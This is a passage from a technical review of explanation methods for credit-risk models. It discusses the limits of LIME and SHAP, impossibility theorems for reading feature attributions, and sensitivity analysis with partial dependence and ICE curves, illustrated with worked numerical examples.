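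Suppose the $n$ inputs are independent and standardised (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the user has switched off the sorting into bins described below. Each input then adds 1, on average, to the squared distance $d^2$ between the average applicant and a random one, so $d^2$ is about $n$. The weight is $\exp(-n / 1.125n)$, or 0.41, whatever the number of inputs. When LIME explains the average applicant, a typical random applicant therefore counts 41% as much as an exact copy of the average one. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, conclude that the default width "cannot be regarded as truly local".

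Explanations are worse for unusual applicants, because by default LIME centres its artificial records on the average of the data. The weights pull that centre towards the applicant, but not far. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the centre of the weighted records as $x/(1+\sigma^2)$ for standardised inputs. For Tejero's 19-input mortgage network, $\sigma^2$ is about 10.7. If a borrower were two standard deviations above average on some input, the weighted records would be centred only 0.17 standard deviations above average, with 96% of the population's spread. With three inputs the centre would be at 0.74, so the explanation becomes less local as inputs are added, even though the figure of 0.41 stays the same.

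Because these records follow a normal distribution, each coefficient is approximately the network's average slope over all of them. Two borrowers at opposite ends of the range can therefore receive almost the same explanation, even if the network responds to them in opposite ways. The library has an option to centre the records on the applicant instead, but they remain just as widely spread. According to *LIME and Neighborhood*, the R version of LIME uses yet another default kernel width, the square root of the number of inputs, so the choice of programming language can change the explanation.

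### Quartile bins and two rounds of theory

By default, the library also sorts each input into four bins with equal shares of the data. The surrogate uses only whether a record falls in the same bin as the applicant, which makes the output easy to read. *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues, 2021) shows the output for a LendingClub loan that a boosted-tree model classed as fully paid. The main reasons listed were that total payments, at \$18,127.90, exceeded \$13,550.68, and that there had been no recoveries (money collected after the lender has written a loan off).

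No lender has either figure when it decides on an application. The model had learned from what happened after the loan was made, which also explains why every model in the study was more than 99% accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues had promoted LIME partly as a way to catch such leaks. The evidence of a leak was at the top of the list, but the study presents the items as reasoning that developers could pass on to users.

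Garreau and von Luxburg worked out mathematically what LIME computes. Their first paper covered a simplified version of the method applied to linear models. They found that the coefficients are proportional to the model's true slopes, and that inputs the model doesn't use get a coefficient of about zero. But some widths can remove an important input from the surrogate. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, a width of 1 gave coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1, and a width of 0.53 removed the second input altogether. The surrogate's prediction for the case itself was also generally wrong, and adding more artificial records would not eliminate the error.

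Their second paper, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default software and corrected the first on one point. With the default weights, the width has no effect on the coefficients for a linear model, so it cannot erase an input. The number of bins can. When the kernel is wide, their formula for the coefficient of input $j$ simplifies to

$$\beta_j \approx \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{input } j \text{ in the applicant's bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{input } j \text{ in another bin}]$$

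In the scorecard from the first section, each percentage point of utilisation adds 0.03 to $z$. If utilisation is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, an applicant at 55% falls in the third quartile, which averages 62.5%, while the other three quartiles together average 45.8%. LIME's coefficient is therefore 0.03 × 16.7, or +0.5. An applicant at 45% falls in the second quartile and gets −0.5. With five bins instead of four, both applicants fall in the middle bin and get zero, because that bin averages 50% and so do the other four combined.

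The scorecard penalises extra utilisation equally in all these cases. A binned coefficient compares the applicant's range with the other ranges, so its sign does not show whether more utilisation would raise or lower the risk. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that all applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, whereas two nearly identical applicants on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different ones.

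For non-linear models, kernel width matters again. In a test on wine data, changing it reversed the sign of a coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend a wide kernel and consider the default satisfactory (they give it as $\sqrt{0.75n}$, slightly wider than in the documentation). Shrestha and colleagues reject the same default, but the two groups have different aims. A wide kernel gives a repeatable comparison across the whole population. With binning on, even a record that differs from the applicant on every input keeps a weight of 0.41. Anyone who wants to know how the network behaves close to the applicant needs a narrower kernel, which gives noisier results.

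### Ranking by coefficient or by effect

With the bins switched off, the surrogate is an ordinary linear model. An analyst can rank its inputs by coefficient, which is the change in output per unit of input, or by effect, which is the coefficient times the applicant's value. LIME standardises the inputs first, so the applicant's value is the number of standard deviations above or below the average.

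Suppose LIME recovers the scorecard exactly. The average applicant has 30% utilisation, two inquiries and a ten-year-old account, and the standard deviations are 30 percentage points, two inquiries and six years. The applicant in question has 40% utilisation, six inquiries and a four-year-old account.

| Input | Coefficient per standard deviation | Applicant's value | Effect on $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
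| Utilisation | 0.90 | +0.33 | 0.30 |
| Inquiries | 0.50 | +2.00 | 1.00 |
| Age of oldest account | −0.48 | −1.00 | 0.48 |

Utilisation ranks first by coefficient but last by effect, because this applicant's utilisation is close to average. A notice with two reasons would list utilisation and inquiries if ranked by coefficient, but inquiries and account age if ranked by effect. The effect is the better basis for reason codes, and it equals the SHAP attribution for a linear model. The coefficient is more useful for judging how sensitive the score is to each input.

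The library lists ten inputs by default, and for any list longer than six it selects the inputs by effect but sorts them by coefficient. A lender that takes the first four items from an unbinned list is therefore ranking by sensitivity, perhaps without realising it. With the bins on, the coefficient and the effect are the same number, because the applicant's simplified value is always 1. Leaving an input off the list barely changes the coefficients of the rest, because LIME draws the inputs independently of one another, but the explanation no longer shows that input's contribution.

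### Sampling noise

Since the artificial records are random, two runs on the same applicant can give different answers. Tan and colleagues traced much of this instability to the weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues had expected to make LIME fairly robust to the noise. Tan's team worked mainly with images, where LIME switches patches of a picture on and off and the default width is only 0.25. With 20 patches, a record with half of them switched off has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Such records barely affect the fit, so the ridge penalty dominates and pushes the coefficients towards zero. In one example, two runs with 16,384 records each produced explanations whose overlap scored below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

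Their remedy is to draw nearby records more often, instead of drawing records everywhere and then giving most of them little weight. It converges to the same answer as LIME with far fewer records. The remedy is less necessary for credit models that use the default tabular width, since Garreau and von Luxburg found the ridge penalty almost irrelevant there. It becomes important with a narrower kernel, because at a width of 0.5 with 19 standardised inputs, a typical record has a weight of about $3 \times 10^{-17}$.

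Lenders can measure the noise directly. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, several of them at the Italian credit-information company CRIF, proposed running LIME repeatedly on one applicant and calculating two indices, both from 0 to 100:

- The **Variables Stability Index** takes every pair of runs and averages the share of listed inputs that the two have in common.
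- The **Coefficients Stability Index** puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and records how often the intervals from two runs overlap, averaged over the inputs.

They tested the indices on boosted trees with 20 inputs, trained on 56,311 loan records pooled from Italian lenders. For one good payer, ten runs with well-chosen settings gave nearly the same reasons, but with a poor choice of width and penalty, the reasons varied visibly from run to run. The check took about ten seconds on a laptop. In an earlier model with 100 inputs, LIME could hardly separate important inputs from irrelevant ones, because in so many dimensions every record is about equally far away.

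Imprecise estimates can score well on the second index because their intervals are wide and overlap easily. Visani and colleagues also acknowledge that neither index measures whether the explanation is close to the model. A method that gave every applicant the same list would score 100 on the first index.

### Poor fit

The usual measure of closeness is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and a negative value means the surrogate does worse than a constant (*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, 2026). The library returns $R^2$ with every explanation, so a lender should check it. In the toy example it is 0.89, even though the surrogate's estimate of the applicant's own $z$ is off by 0.23.

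Widening the kernel tends to make the explanation more stable but worsen its fit. A wider kernel covers more of the network's curvature, which a straight line cannot match, while a narrower one leaves less data to determine the line. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) confirmed both tendencies on a one-input example in *OptiLIME*. Their procedure searches for the widest kernel that achieves a minimum $R^2$, such as 0.9. This makes the compromise explicit, but the user still has to choose the minimum. *OptiLIME* also proposes dropping the ridge penalty, because the penalty is meant for noisy data and a network's outputs contain no noise.

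Shrestha and colleagues replace LIME's straight line with hinge functions, which are flat up to some point and sloped beyond it, like the ReLU units inside many networks. They also draw the records around the case itself. On a diabetes dataset with nine inputs, they measured how far each surrogate was from a neural network's predicted probabilities. Standard LIME had a typical error of 0.018 at a width of 0.1, but 0.242 at the default width of 2.25, where their own method had an error of 0.139. The test points came from the same kind of sampling that their method trains on, which favours it, but standard LIME's error of 24 percentage points would still be hard to defend in any credit decision. Their surrogate fits better but has several slopes per input, so it no longer gives one coefficient per reason.

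### A good fit to unrealistic records

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, sort LIME's many variants by whether they address locality, fidelity, stability, interpretability or speed. None of these categories covers a surrogate that is stable and fits well, but on records that could not exist. LIME samples each input independently, so its artificial records don't preserve the relationships between inputs, as Garreau and von Luxburg note. If two fields, such as the initial and remaining principal of a mortgage, always fall in the same quartile in real data, three-quarters of the artificial records will put them in different quartiles.

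$R^2$ cannot detect this because the library computes it on the same artificial records. LIME would give three different explanations for the three debt-ratio networks of the previous section, as interventional SHAP did, even though the networks agree on every real applicant. Garreau and von Luxburg add that the normal distributions LIME draws from fit financial data poorly, since extreme values are more common in financial data than in a normal distribution.

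Some variants use more plausible records. DLIME uses only real cases from the training data, grouped by similarity, which also removes the randomness. Visani and colleagues warn that it may approximate the model badly where there are few such cases, and an applicant with an unusual file has few similar cases. MPS-LIME takes the dependencies between inputs into account, and CVAE-LIME trains a second neural network to produce realistic records. Both have the same difficulty as conditional SHAP. When two inputs always move together in the sample, regression cannot separate their effects, and the split between them depends on the penalty or on which one the selection step happens to keep.

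## Why an attribution does not show which way an input pushes

SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The resulting attributions do not directly show whether the estimated risk would rise or fall if an input increased slightly. In a linear scorecard, a reader can work out the direction from the input's attribution and how far the applicant's value is from the average. This no longer works when a network's response is non-monotonic, and several research groups have tried to establish how much a reader can still learn from an attribution.

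### Two applicants with the same attribution

Suppose a network's risk index depends only on card utilisation $u$, measured from 0 (none of the limit) to 1 (all of it):

$$f(u) = 4(u - 0.5)^2$$

Risk is lowest when an applicant uses half the limit, and it rises towards both ends of the range. If the background sample covers the range evenly, the average index is 1/3. With only one input, SHAP has nothing to divide between inputs and no other input to fill in, so its conditional and interventional versions agree. The attribution is the applicant's index minus 1/3, and the slope of the index is $8(u - 0.5)$.

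| Utilisation | Risk index | SHAP attribution | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | +0.307 | −3.2 |
| 21.1% | 0.333 | 0 | −2.3 |
| 30% | 0.16 | −0.173 | −1.6 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.333 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.16 | −0.173 | +1.6 |
| 78.9% | 0.333 | 0 | +2.3 |
| 90% | 0.64 | +0.307 | +3.2 |

The applicants at 30% and 70% utilisation get the same attribution, −0.173. Both would learn that their utilisation lowered their risk, which is true relative to the average. But if each borrows another 5% of the limit, the first applicant's index falls from 0.16 to 0.09 and the second's rises from 0.16 to 0.25. At about 21% and 79% the attribution is zero, so utilisation would not appear in the list of reasons, even though the index changes faster with utilisation there than at 30% or 70%.

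Reading a positive attribution as "more would raise the risk" and a negative one as "more would lower it" is right for exactly half of the applicants in this example. A different background sample would not separate the applicants at 30% and 70%, because it subtracts the same number from both indices.

The toy network from the first section behaves the same way. For an applicant who uses 40% of the limit and has no inquiries, measured against a baseline of no utilisation and no inquiries, utilisation gets an attribution of −0.3 on the log-odds scale. Yet using another 10% of the limit would raise the log-odds by 0.3.

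### LIME between the slope and the average

LIME reports a fitted slope, which seems closer to what the applicant needs, though how close depends on the kernel width. The next table gives the slope LIME would find for the applicant at 30%, with the quartile bins switched off. The calculation uses the library's weighting formula and a very large number of artificial records spread evenly from 0 to 1.

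| Kernel width | LIME slope at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −1.60 |
| 0.1 | −1.58 |
| 0.2 | −1.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.22 |
| 0.94 | −0.06 |
| Very wide | 0 |

In a model with 19 inputs, the library's default kernel width would be equivalent to 0.94 on this scale. At that width, LIME loses nearly all of the slope because the records on the far side of the dip cancel out those on the near side. The applicant at 70% gets the same numbers with the opposite sign, so with a wide kernel the two explanations again become almost identical.

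With its default bins, LIME produces the same error as SHAP. The applicants at 30% and 70% fall in the second and third quartiles, and the index averages 0.083 in each. For both applicants, the index averages 0.417 across the other three quartiles. With a wide kernel, LIME therefore gives both a coefficient of −0.33, the difference between the two averages.

### Why no rule for reading attributions can be safe

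*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves that no rule for inferring which way an input pushes from its attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. This holds even if the rule uses the size of the attribution as well as its sign, or the attributions of all the inputs together.

Reading an attribution can be treated as a statistical test. The reader sees only the attributions and must decide how the model behaves when one input moves within a fixed distance of the applicant's value. For recourse, the reader chooses between "the output rises" and "the output falls". To judge whether the model relies on an input it should ignore, the reader chooses between "the output varies" and "the output stays flat".

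For the recourse version, let sensitivity be the probability of answering "rises" when the output does rise, and specificity the probability of answering "falls" when it falls. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a biased coin that gives "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which sum to 1. The theorem states that for every test based on the attributions,

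$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

These figures are the test's worst-case results across all the models the lender might have, so no test can guarantee better results than the coin.

The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. The class of models must be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks is. The background sample must also include cases outside the neighbourhood in question, because the proof relies on adjusting the model's outputs for those cases.

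The idea of the proof is to keep a model's behaviour near the applicant and change it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value one likes. The utilisation example needs only two hidden units:

$$g(u) = 0.08 + 1.6\max(0,\,u - 0.25) - 0.931\max(0,\,u - 0.35)$$

This second network is flat up to 25% utilisation, rises with a slope of 1.6 until 35%, and then rises more gently to 0.675 at full utilisation. Like the first network, it has an average of 1/3 over the range and an index of 0.16 at 30%.

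| For the applicant at 30% | First network, $f$ | Second network, $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk index | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| SHAP attribution | −0.173 | −0.173 |
| Slope | −1.6 | +1.6 |

An applicant who sees the prediction and the attribution cannot tell which of the two networks the lender uses, so whatever rule they apply, they must answer "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both. They are then right about the second network with probability $p$ and about the first with probability $1 - p$, which gives the bound. For models with many inputs, the same construction works on a sum of one-input curves, because linearity lets us adjust each curve separately.

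Networks that behave identically near the applicant can also produce different attributions. Suppose the second network keeps its shape up to 35% utilisation but then declines to 0.14 at full utilisation. Its predictions near 30% stay the same, but the average falls to 0.16. The applicant's attribution is now zero because it depends on how the network treats people who have used their whole limit.

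A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, but how often an attribution's sign misleads depends on the shape of the curve. On the utilisation curve, the sign is misleading for half of the applicants. If the curve's lowest point were at 30% utilisation instead of 50%, the sign would be misleading for about 35% of them.

### Networks trained on real data

Training might still tend to produce networks whose attributions track their slopes. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, including a wine-quality dataset and the image collection CIFAR-10, and computed SHAP values and Integrated Gradients. They then compared what a reader would infer from the attributions with how the networks responded when an input changed.

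Neither method did better than random guessing. On the wine data, the reader had to decide whether the output rose or fell as an input increased, and on the images, the reader had to decide whether the output varied at all.

Accuracy alone would have made SHAP look better than it was. If the output rises in 80% of cases, a reader who always answers "rises" is right 80% of the time without using an explanation. The experiment therefore also included a plot of how often each test was right when the output rose against how often it was right when the output fell, and the SHAP results lay near the line expected from random guessing. The data were about wine and images rather than loan applications, so the results give no error rate for a lender's model, but they make it hard to argue that the theorem concerns only artificial functions.

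### How much one must already know about the model

The two networks in the table above differ in shape, and someone who knew that the response was a parabola with its lowest point at 50% could tell them apart. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define this dependence on background knowledge precisely. They start with all the models a person considers possible, remove those that give the applicant a different prediction, and then remove those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second step can narrow down the predictions the remaining models could make for a random sample of other cases.

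Interventional SHAP is completely uninformative in this sense if the possible models are decision trees of any depth. Its attributions depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for records that share at least one value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate each record that shares no value with the applicant in its own tiny region and predict anything there without changing the attributions.

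If the tree's depth is limited, it eventually runs out of regions and SHAP becomes informative. The proof compares the tree with a sample of more than $2^K$ cases, where $K$ is the maximum depth. $2^K$ is 64 for a depth of six and about a million for a depth of 20. The proof also covers a single tree, whereas boosted credit models add up hundreds of trees.

Gradients, which are the model's slopes at the applicant's values, have the same weakness when those slopes can change abruptly. Adding a ripple of $0.001\sin(5000u)$ to the utilisation curve changes no applicant's index by more than 0.001, but it can change the slope at a given point by as much as 5, which is enough to reverse the slope's sign anywhere in the range. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients give no information about a model that might contain such ripples, but become informative once there is a limit on how quickly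 the slope can change.

Closely related inputs make this problem worse for SHAP. If two inputs always have the same value in real data, interventional SHAP can be uninformative even for functions that are constant on the cells of a simple grid. As with the three debt-ratio networks earlier, changing the model's outputs for records that no borrower could have can change the attributions without changing any prediction for a real borrower.

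An explanation counts as informative if it rules out at least one possible behaviour of the model, even one that has nothing to do with whether an applicant should borrow more or less. This is a weak requirement, but it still gives lenders a reason to publish more than the attributions. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable the model or the explanation is around the applicant. They consider uninformative explanations less of a problem in exploring data or debugging code than in legal settings, where the recipient has to be able to rely on them.

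### Advice that has to change abruptly

One could respond to these results by designing a new kind of attribution that shows applicants which way to change their inputs to get a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) examines whether such a method could also be stable, so that nearly identical applicants receive nearly identical explanations.

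A list of attributions can be read as a direction that shows which inputs to change, which way and in what proportion. Suppose an applicant wants a certain improvement, such as a given rise in their credit score, but can change their inputs only by a limited amount, since few people can double their income in a month. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever such an improvement is possible within that limit, the applicant can achieve it by following the direction the method gives. This definition is lenient, because the method may give any direction that works and the overall size of the attributions does not matter. A method is robust if a slight change in an applicant's details never makes the attributions jump.

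Each property is easy to achieve alone. But however one measures the improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can have both. A simple curve is enough to show why. Suppose the maximum loan is \$20,000 and the risk index is highest for a request of \$10,000:

$$r(s) = 1 - 4(s - 0.5)^2$$

where $s$ is the requested amount as a share of the maximum. An applicant can change the request by up to \$4,000 and wants to lower the index by at least 0.1. Someone asking for less than \$9,250 can achieve this only by asking for less, and someone asking for more than \$10,750 only by asking for more. In between, either direction works. An attribution that never jumps has to pass through zero somewhere between \$9,250 and \$10,750. At that point it gives no advice, although the applicant has two ways to improve the result.

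SHAP is perfectly stable in this example but fails on recourse, because it gives requests of \$9,000 and \$11,000 the same attribution, +0.323. If a positive number means "ask for more", the first applicant gets bad advice, and if it means "ask for less", the second one does. Fokkema and colleagues also constructed examples in which LIME, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad fail. SmoothGrad averages a network's slopes over many slightly altered copies of a case. It is provably robust, so the theorem implies that it gives no usable recourse for some models.

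These results make it harder to use stability as a mark of quality. If two similar applicants receive opposite advice, the method may be noisy, as LIME often is, or the applicants may be on opposite sides of a peak and need opposite advice. A stability index cannot distinguish these cases. Fokkema and colleagues propose letting a method return several attributions, so that an applicant near the peak would see both options. The conflict also disappears for linear models and some wider classes of function, but it occurs even with quadratic functions, as it does here.

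### When an input that cannot matter comes first

The results so far concern direction, but Huang and Marques-Silva raised the more basic objection that SHAP can give a nonzero attribution to an input that could not have affected the applicant's prediction and zero to the input that determined it. They began by comparing the SHAP software with exact Shapley values. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they report that the two almost never ranked the inputs in the same order. They then found that the exact values also had problems.

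They define relevance through logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are, and it is minimal if removing any input would lose that guarantee. An input is relevant if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant input is also missing from every minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction.

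*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs. Translated into credit terms, one input records whether the loan is secured, and the other records whether the applicant has made recent inquiries. The risk index is 1 for every secured loan. For unsecured loans, it is 1.5 with recent inquiries and −0.5 without. All four combinations are equally common, and the applicant in this example has a secured loan and recent inquiries.

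| Known inputs | Average index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Secured | 1 |
| Recent inquiries | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The security alone guarantees the applicant's index of 1, so changing inquiries would not affect it. Yet security raises the average by 0.25 if it becomes known first and lowers it by 0.25 if it becomes known second, so its attribution is zero. Inquiries get the whole 0.25 difference between the applicant's index and the average. Choosing between the conditional and interventional versions would not help, because the two inputs are independent and both versions give the same result. As in the utilisation example, SHAP averages effects of opposite sign and they cancel.

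Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs in which changing any one of three inputs would reverse the decision. The fourth input is irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value in absolute value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of inputs from four upwards, there are yes-or-no classifiers for which an irrelevant input ranks first. Later examples by Létoffé and colleagues include continuous models whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate, so the problem does not require sudden jumps in the output.

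In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva answer the objection that their results might depend on how they define a minimal set. They reply that most of their examples have only one such set, which is also the smallest, so counting only the smallest sets would make no difference. They also acknowledge the criticism that their classifiers are small and purpose-built, and that counterexamples should come from complex models in practical use. This objection is stronger, because a proof that bad cases exist for every number of inputs does not show how often a trained credit network produces them.

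Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent defence of SHAP that acknowledges the criticisms but points to discoveries published in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rely on SHAP.

A better defence is that relevance and SHAP measure different things. In the secured-loan example, people with recent inquiries have a higher average index than people without them, and the SHAP value reflects part of that difference. The attribution is accurate as a comparison with a population, but it misleads an applicant who takes it as a reason for their own result. A notice that listed recent inquiries would encourage applicants to read it that way.

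### Repaired scores without a direction

The same researchers have proposed a repair. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) blames the flaws entirely on the value function, so Shapley's formula can stay as it is. The new value function is

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the inputs in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a numerical output, "guarantees" means keeping the output within a chosen tolerance. In the secured-loan example, every set that includes the security has a value of 1 and every other set 0, so the security scores 1 and inquiries score 0. In general, an input's score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. The new value function also works for models that output categories, such as "approve" and "refuse", without converting the categories to numbers.

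*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a simple change to the SHAP software that corrects some of the problems. A separate program, nuSHAP, estimates the new scores by sampling. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of records, so a set of inputs may pass even if a record outside the sample violates it.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five inputs that nuSHAP and SHAP ranked highest on eleven datasets. Their similarity measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. The average similarity was 0.37 for a logistic regression on census data about income, 0.84 for a decision tree on a small flower dataset, and zero for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, but this is too strong for the smallest datasets. The comparison confirms that the two programs measure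 different things, but it cannot by itself show which list would be more useful to an applicant.

The repaired scores still do not show which way an input pushes the output. Fixing more inputs can never undo a guarantee, so no input's contribution is negative. In the utilisation example, the single input scores 1 at both 30% and 70% utilisation.

For networks with a continuous output, the attributions also depend on the tolerance. If every input affects the output at least slightly and the tolerance is very small, only the complete set of inputs guarantees the prediction. Shapley's rule then gives each input the same share, which would be 1/19 for each input of Tejero's mortgage network. A larger tolerance would give the inputs different shares, but their ranking would depend on the tolerance chosen. The problem is smaller if the lender explains the decision to refuse rather than the score,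 because many different scores lead to the same decision.

### What can still be read from an attribution

An attribution is still correct in its literal sense. At 30% utilisation, the applicant's index is 0.173 below the average of the background sample, and in a model with several inputs the attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's index and that average. Anyone who needs to know how a score came to differ from a stated reference can use them, with the reservations about the value function that apply to any division of a joint effect.

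Attributions also reveal more in an additive model, one whose output is a sum of separate curves, $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. There, as Günther and colleagues note, interventional SHAP recovers each curve up to a constant:

$$\phi_j(x) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

A single attribution still gives no slope, as the utilisation example shows, but the difference between two people's attributions for the same input equals the difference in height between two points on that input's curve. A validator can plot many applicants' attributions against their utilisation and see the dip at 50%. This works only if the curve has no unexpected bends between the plotted points. Günther and colleagues proved that even for additive models, SHAP is uninformative if the individual curves can be arbitrarily complicated, and they extended their results to any finite number of explanations. If the model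 has interactions, the plotted points scatter, because people with the same utilisation get different attributions.

If a model's response to an input is monotonic and the applicant is compared with one reference case, the sign of the input's attribution shows whether the applicant's value is above or below the reference value. Interventional SHAP averages differences between the model's output with the applicant's value and its output with the reference value, with the other inputs held fixed within each difference. If the output never falls as the input rises, each difference is zero or positive when the applicant's value is higher than the reference value, and zero or negative when it is lower. If the response to every input is monotonic and the reference has the best possible value of each input, as in the points-below-maximum rule, no attribution can reduce the estimated risk, and each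 one is a candidate for the list of reasons.

With a mixed background sample, the sign is less clear even in this favourable case. Suppose risk is $u^2$, which always rises with utilisation, and the background sample again covers the range evenly. The average risk is 1/3, so an applicant with 55% utilisation gets an attribution of about −0.03. The attribution is negative even though their utilisation is above the 50% average and using more would raise their risk.

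In a monotone network, the constraint sets the direction, so the lender knows it before running SHAP. In an unconstrained network, someone has to change the input and observe the output to find the direction. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough of these tests can detect whether the output varies near the applicant, if the output cannot change too abruptly.

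## What changing the inputs reveals, and how it can mislead

To find out whether more borrowing would raise or lower an applicant's estimated risk, an analyst has to change the amount borrowed and run the network again. Sensitivity analysis does this systematically. Its methods differ in how far they move an input, how they treat the other inputs, and whether they describe one applicant or an average over many. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish local methods, which examine a model around one point, from global methods, which vary all the inputs across their ranges. They also warn that people in economics and finance often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean measuring a prediction's overall uncertainty, without identifying which inputs that uncertainty comes from.

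### One input at a time

The simplest form of sensitivity analysis starts from a base case, such as an average borrower. The analyst moves one input to a low value and then a high one, records the outputs, and returns the input to its base value before moving the next. A tornado diagram shows the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. Most practitioners use the term "sensitivity analysis" only for this exercise, according to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026). The results are easy to interpret because only one input moves at a time, so that input must have caused any change in the output.

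Testing an input at only two values can completely miss a non-monotonic response. The utilisation curve from the previous section, $4(u-0.5)^2$, gives a risk index of 0.64 at both 10% and 90% utilisation. A bar drawn between those two outputs has no length, so utilisation would come last in the diagram. Testing more values would reveal the dip but not interactions, because the other inputs stay at their base-case values.

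Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made a geometric argument against the method. Suppose each of $n$ inputs has a range of length 1, so that all possible records form a cube with the base case at its centre. Moving one input at a time never takes a record more than 1/2 from the centre. Every record tested therefore lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball fills a fraction

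$$\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{2^n\,\Gamma(n/2+1)}$$

of it, where $\Gamma$ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. The fraction is about 52% for three inputs and 0.25% for ten. For the 19 inputs of Tejero's mortgage network it is less than one part in ten million. Even this is generous, since the records lie on $n$ lines through the centre and leave the rest of the ball empty.

The argument shows that the method covers little of the cube, but how much that matters depends on the model and on where real borrowers fall. If the model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, the $n$ lines are enough to recover all of them, and real borrowers don't fill the cube either. The serious loss is in the corners, where several inputs are bad at once, because we would expect many of the borrowers who default to be there.

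### The slope at the applicant's own values

If the step becomes very small, the result is a gradient, which gives one slope for each input at one applicant's values. An analyst can use it to answer the question about the utilisation curve that SHAP could not, because the slopes at 30% and 70% utilisation have opposite signs. Each slope is measured per unit of input, such as a dollar of income or one credit inquiry, so the analyst has to put the slopes on a common scale before comparing them, for example by multiplying each slope by its input's standard deviation.

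A slope is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes in an input. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that gradients can miss a threshold that lies away from the data. For example, a network might add 2 to the log-odds of default as a mortgage goes from 98% to 100% of the home's value, but not respond to changes in the ratio outside that band. If the lender has no mortgages in the band, every borrower's slope is zero, even though the ratio adds 2 to the log-odds for borrowers above the band relative to those below it. Computing slopes at many points across the range would find the threshold if some of the points fell inside the band.

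### Average curves and individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one input changes. The analyst gives every borrower in a sample the same value of that input, leaves their other inputs alone, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for a range of values:

$$PD_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x,\; \mathbf{x}_{i,-j})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{i,-j}$ stands for all of borrower $i$'s inputs except input $j$. The toy network from the first section shows what can go wrong. Suppose half the borrowers have no inquiries and half have three.

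| Utilisation | $z$, no inquiries | $z$, three inquiries | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.00 |
| 30% | −3.6 | −2.1 | −2.85 |
| 80% | −2.1 | −0.6 | −1.35 |

The average estimated risk rises throughout as utilisation increases, but for half of the borrowers the estimated risk falls until utilisation reaches 30%. A validator who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that the network was monotonic in utilisation.

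In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for each borrower. The partial dependence curve is the average of these. The two middle columns of the table give the ICE curves for the toy network, and the dip is clear in the first. When the curves start at very different heights, it helps to subtract each curve's starting value or plot the slopes instead.

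Goldstein and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 white wines. On average, the predicted score rose with pH. For many of the low-alcohol wines, it fell and then rose. The data contained no low-alcohol wines at the pH values where the curves turned up, and they attributed the upturn to extrapolation, probably from the stronger wines. They recommend marking each case's actual value on its curve, because every other point is a prediction about an altered record.

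### An input with no average effect

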